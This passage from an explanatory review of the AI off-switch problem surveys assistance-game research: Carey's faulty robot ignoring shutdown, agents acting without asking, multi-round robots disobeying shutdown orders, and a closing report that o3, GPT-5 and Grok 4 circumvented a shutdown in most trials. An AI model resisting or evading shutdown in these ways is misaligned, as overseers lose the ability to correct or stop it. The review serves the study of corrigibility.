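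Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops looking for evidence once it expects that more would not be worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. It then maximizes the average of the remaining hypotheses, like the reward-averaging planner. In his view, any learning rule we know how to write down would leave that average far from real human values. Even a perfect rule would not make the AI accept correction, although nobody would need to correct it.

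They disagree mainly about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that no evidence can correct. Russell's 99.9% figure describes results, and it is hard to know in advance which errors are that harmless. In Marklund and colleagues' three-stage task, a small mistake about an intermediate reward led to the worst possible outcome.

Russell also considered the option "do nothing, keep observing". He argued that the AI would propose this too and let people refuse, unless it was certain that waiting was harmless. A determinized planner can be wrongly certain of this. It values postponing at 10 if the act is good and 0 if it is bad, so postponing never looks worse than switching off. The planner therefore has no reason to ask permission, even though an agent that learns nothing while it waits may later do the harmful act.

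### When the reward hypotheses are wrong

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows how a programming error can remove the incentive to obey in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In one example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the person knows which. In one robot out of ten, a sign error turns the −50 into 54.

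The faulty robot believes that the risky action is worth at least 2 whatever the person knows, so it ignores their advice. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and the action is really worth −50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can raise the average by at most 1.9, since none of them has a result above 2, so the average is negative.

An off switch that the robot can ignore doesn't help. A shutdown order only lets the faulty robot work out which of its two hypotheses is true, and going ahead is better than shutting down under both. A Bayes-optimal planner fails just as a determinized one does, because the error is in the reward hypotheses, not the planning.

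Hard-coding the robot to obey the shutdown command solves this version of the problem. The person recommends the safe action and orders a shutdown if the robot starts the risky one. Sound robots then earn 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can find a route on which the command doesn't work, a faulty robot takes it. Carey considers two ways to discourage this:

- A large reward for shutting down also tempts robots that work properly, so they shut down and achieve nothing.
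- A reward equal to what the robot expects to lose by shutting down makes it indifferent. It then leaves the switch alone if avoiding it has a small cost, but avoids it if that brings a small benefit, such as reusing the switch's parts.

One reply to Carey is to give the agent a much wider range of hypotheses, so that a shutdown order can always be evidence that something is wrong. Carey responds that reasoning over every possible world and value function is intractable, so designers will have to use approximations, and each approximation could contain an error too. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that overrides the rest of the system and whose code people can verify. The agent would still need to have no incentive to remove the module. Carey thinks designers could probably describe such a system within the assistance-game framework.

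Adam Gleave, co-author of *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, defends the framework in a comment on that article. He argues that any method can fail if programmers implement it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. This is a fair defense of assistance games in general, but a less convincing one of the off switch, because people most need an off switch when something else has already failed.

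### When the person makes mistakes

A person's veto is also worth less if they sometimes get it wrong. In the worked case, let p be the probability that the act is good and e the chance that the person gives the wrong answer. Consulting is worth 10p − 10e − 0.5 and acting is worth 20p − 10, so consulting is better than acting if

p < 0.95 − e

With p at 0.6, the agent would rather ask than act as long as the person is wrong less than 35% of the time. With p at 0.9, that limit falls to 5%. Even if the person is never wrong, the agent stops asking once p is above 0.95, because the expected benefit of the answer is then less than the 0.5 lost by asking.

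Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think that deferring is always right. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler has little idea, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. For a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that the incentive to wait is

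Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the person allows the act, and π′ is how fast that probability rises as the act gets better. C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the person's decisions depend on U, and the second is what it would lose if the person overruled it at random. If the robot is certain of U, the first term disappears, and it has no reason to wait for anyone who might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that, when the person has limited rationality, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

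Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had.

Neth adds that the robot may mishear the person. When the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, asking is better than booking by only 0.5, so the robot does better to book without asking if it confuses "yes" and "no" more than about 1.2% of the time.

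The theorem also assumes that the agent maximizes expected reward and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth doubts both assumptions, partly because exact updating is too hard to compute in general. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes can prefer not to learn. In the worked case, a planner that guards against the worst hypothesis values consulting at −0.5, because the act may be bad and consulting takes the person's time. Switching off is worth 0, so the agent switches itself off without asking. This is safe, but the person loses an act that had a 60% chance of being worth 10.

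### When the agent knows something the person does not

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and find that even a robot helping a perfectly rational person should sometimes act without asking.

In their example, someone wants an assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code it has is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

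| Operating system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell which code it has. Someone with version 1.0 refuses, because the average of 3 and −5 is negative, and someone with version 2.0 agrees. The average result is 1.

In the best pair of policies, the assistant runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code, while the person answers as before. The average result rises to 7/4. The person can now also infer from a question that the code is modern. This resembles the handover in the kitchen, with the roles reversed. The meaning of the question depends on what the assistant would have done otherwise.

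Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer at no loss if the person knows everything it knows, or if it can tell the person everything it has observed. But partial improvements in what the person can see or what the assistant can say can make the assistant defer less. In a second example with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the person can see only the first digit of the version number, but asks about only one of the two types of code when the person can see the whole number. Letting the assistant send one more kind of message can also change it from always asking to almost never asking.

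All these policies maximize the shared reward, but Garber and colleagues argue that the reward function may not capture everything the person cares about. A designer who worries about this might accept an average of 1 from an assistant that always asks, instead of 7/4 from one that doesn't. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases occur in practice.

*Human Control* (2023) gives one set of conditions under which an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should. One condition is that the agent knows what the person has observed. Without that knowledge, the agent may not be able to tell what an order to shut down means.

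### More than one round

In the basic game, an agent that switches off gives up only the act in question. Rachel Freedman and Gleave extend the game to 100 rounds in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*. The robot has two possible acts, a and b, worth −1 and 1 each time. It proposes a, and the person tells it to shut down. The robot correctly concludes that a is not worth doing, but it still has 99 rounds to find out about b. So it ignores the order, does nothing for the rest of the round, and proposes b in the next. The person approves, and they can earn 99 instead of 0.

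The repair is to give the person a third answer, "wait". Someone who wants the robot to try something else can now ask it to wait, so an order to shut down means nothing the robot could do is worth doing. A rational person would give that order only when it was correct, and the robot would have no reason to disobey. But people find it hard to judge a plan that covers many rounds, and a robot that knows this may decide the order was a mistake.

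Asking about one simple act at a time makes mistakes less likely, but the more rounds there are, the more questions the human has to answer. Freedman and Gleave point out that few people would want a household robot that asked permission before it picked up each mug. They see some value in "near-corrigible" behavior, such as asking only when the robot is really uncertain, or doing nothing after an order to shut down. Such a robot is less dangerous than one that carries on regardless, but it is safe only if its uncertainty is well calibrated.

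Competition can also increase the penalty for asking. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond) examines whether agents that would defer when acting alone still defer when several interact. In the worked case, the agent asks as long as the penalty for doing so is less than 4. If a rival could take advantage of the delay, the penalty might easily be higher, and the agent would then act without asking.

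### Deference that does not depend on uncertainty

Some researchers prefer not to rely on uncertainty to make an agent accept correction. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no single reward function can guarantee every item on a standard list of corrigibility requirements in all environments with two particular actions. One action turns the agent off, and the other lets it replace its rewards with a constant more than twice as large as anything it could otherwise earn. Nayebi instead gives the agent separate objectives in a fixed order of priority. Safety objectives come first, and the agent considers its task only when choosing among the actions they allow.

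Such a rule would also help the determinized planner that can postpone. If the agent may not disable its switch, its best remaining choice is to consult, which earns 5.5. If it could postpone with the switch intact, it would still postpone forever, but the person could turn the agent off.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem make systems perform much worse, and that whether to accept this loss depends on how likely dangerous resistance is. In one test, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. Telling the models to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

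Researchers at DeepMind then found that three leading models completely stopped resisting when the instructions explained how to shut down. Thorstad concludes that much of the resistance may have come from unclear instructions, and notes that no serious harm was at stake in the test. The models were not assistance-game agents with explicit beliefs about a person's reward function, so these results can't show whether such beliefs would have made them more willing to shut down.
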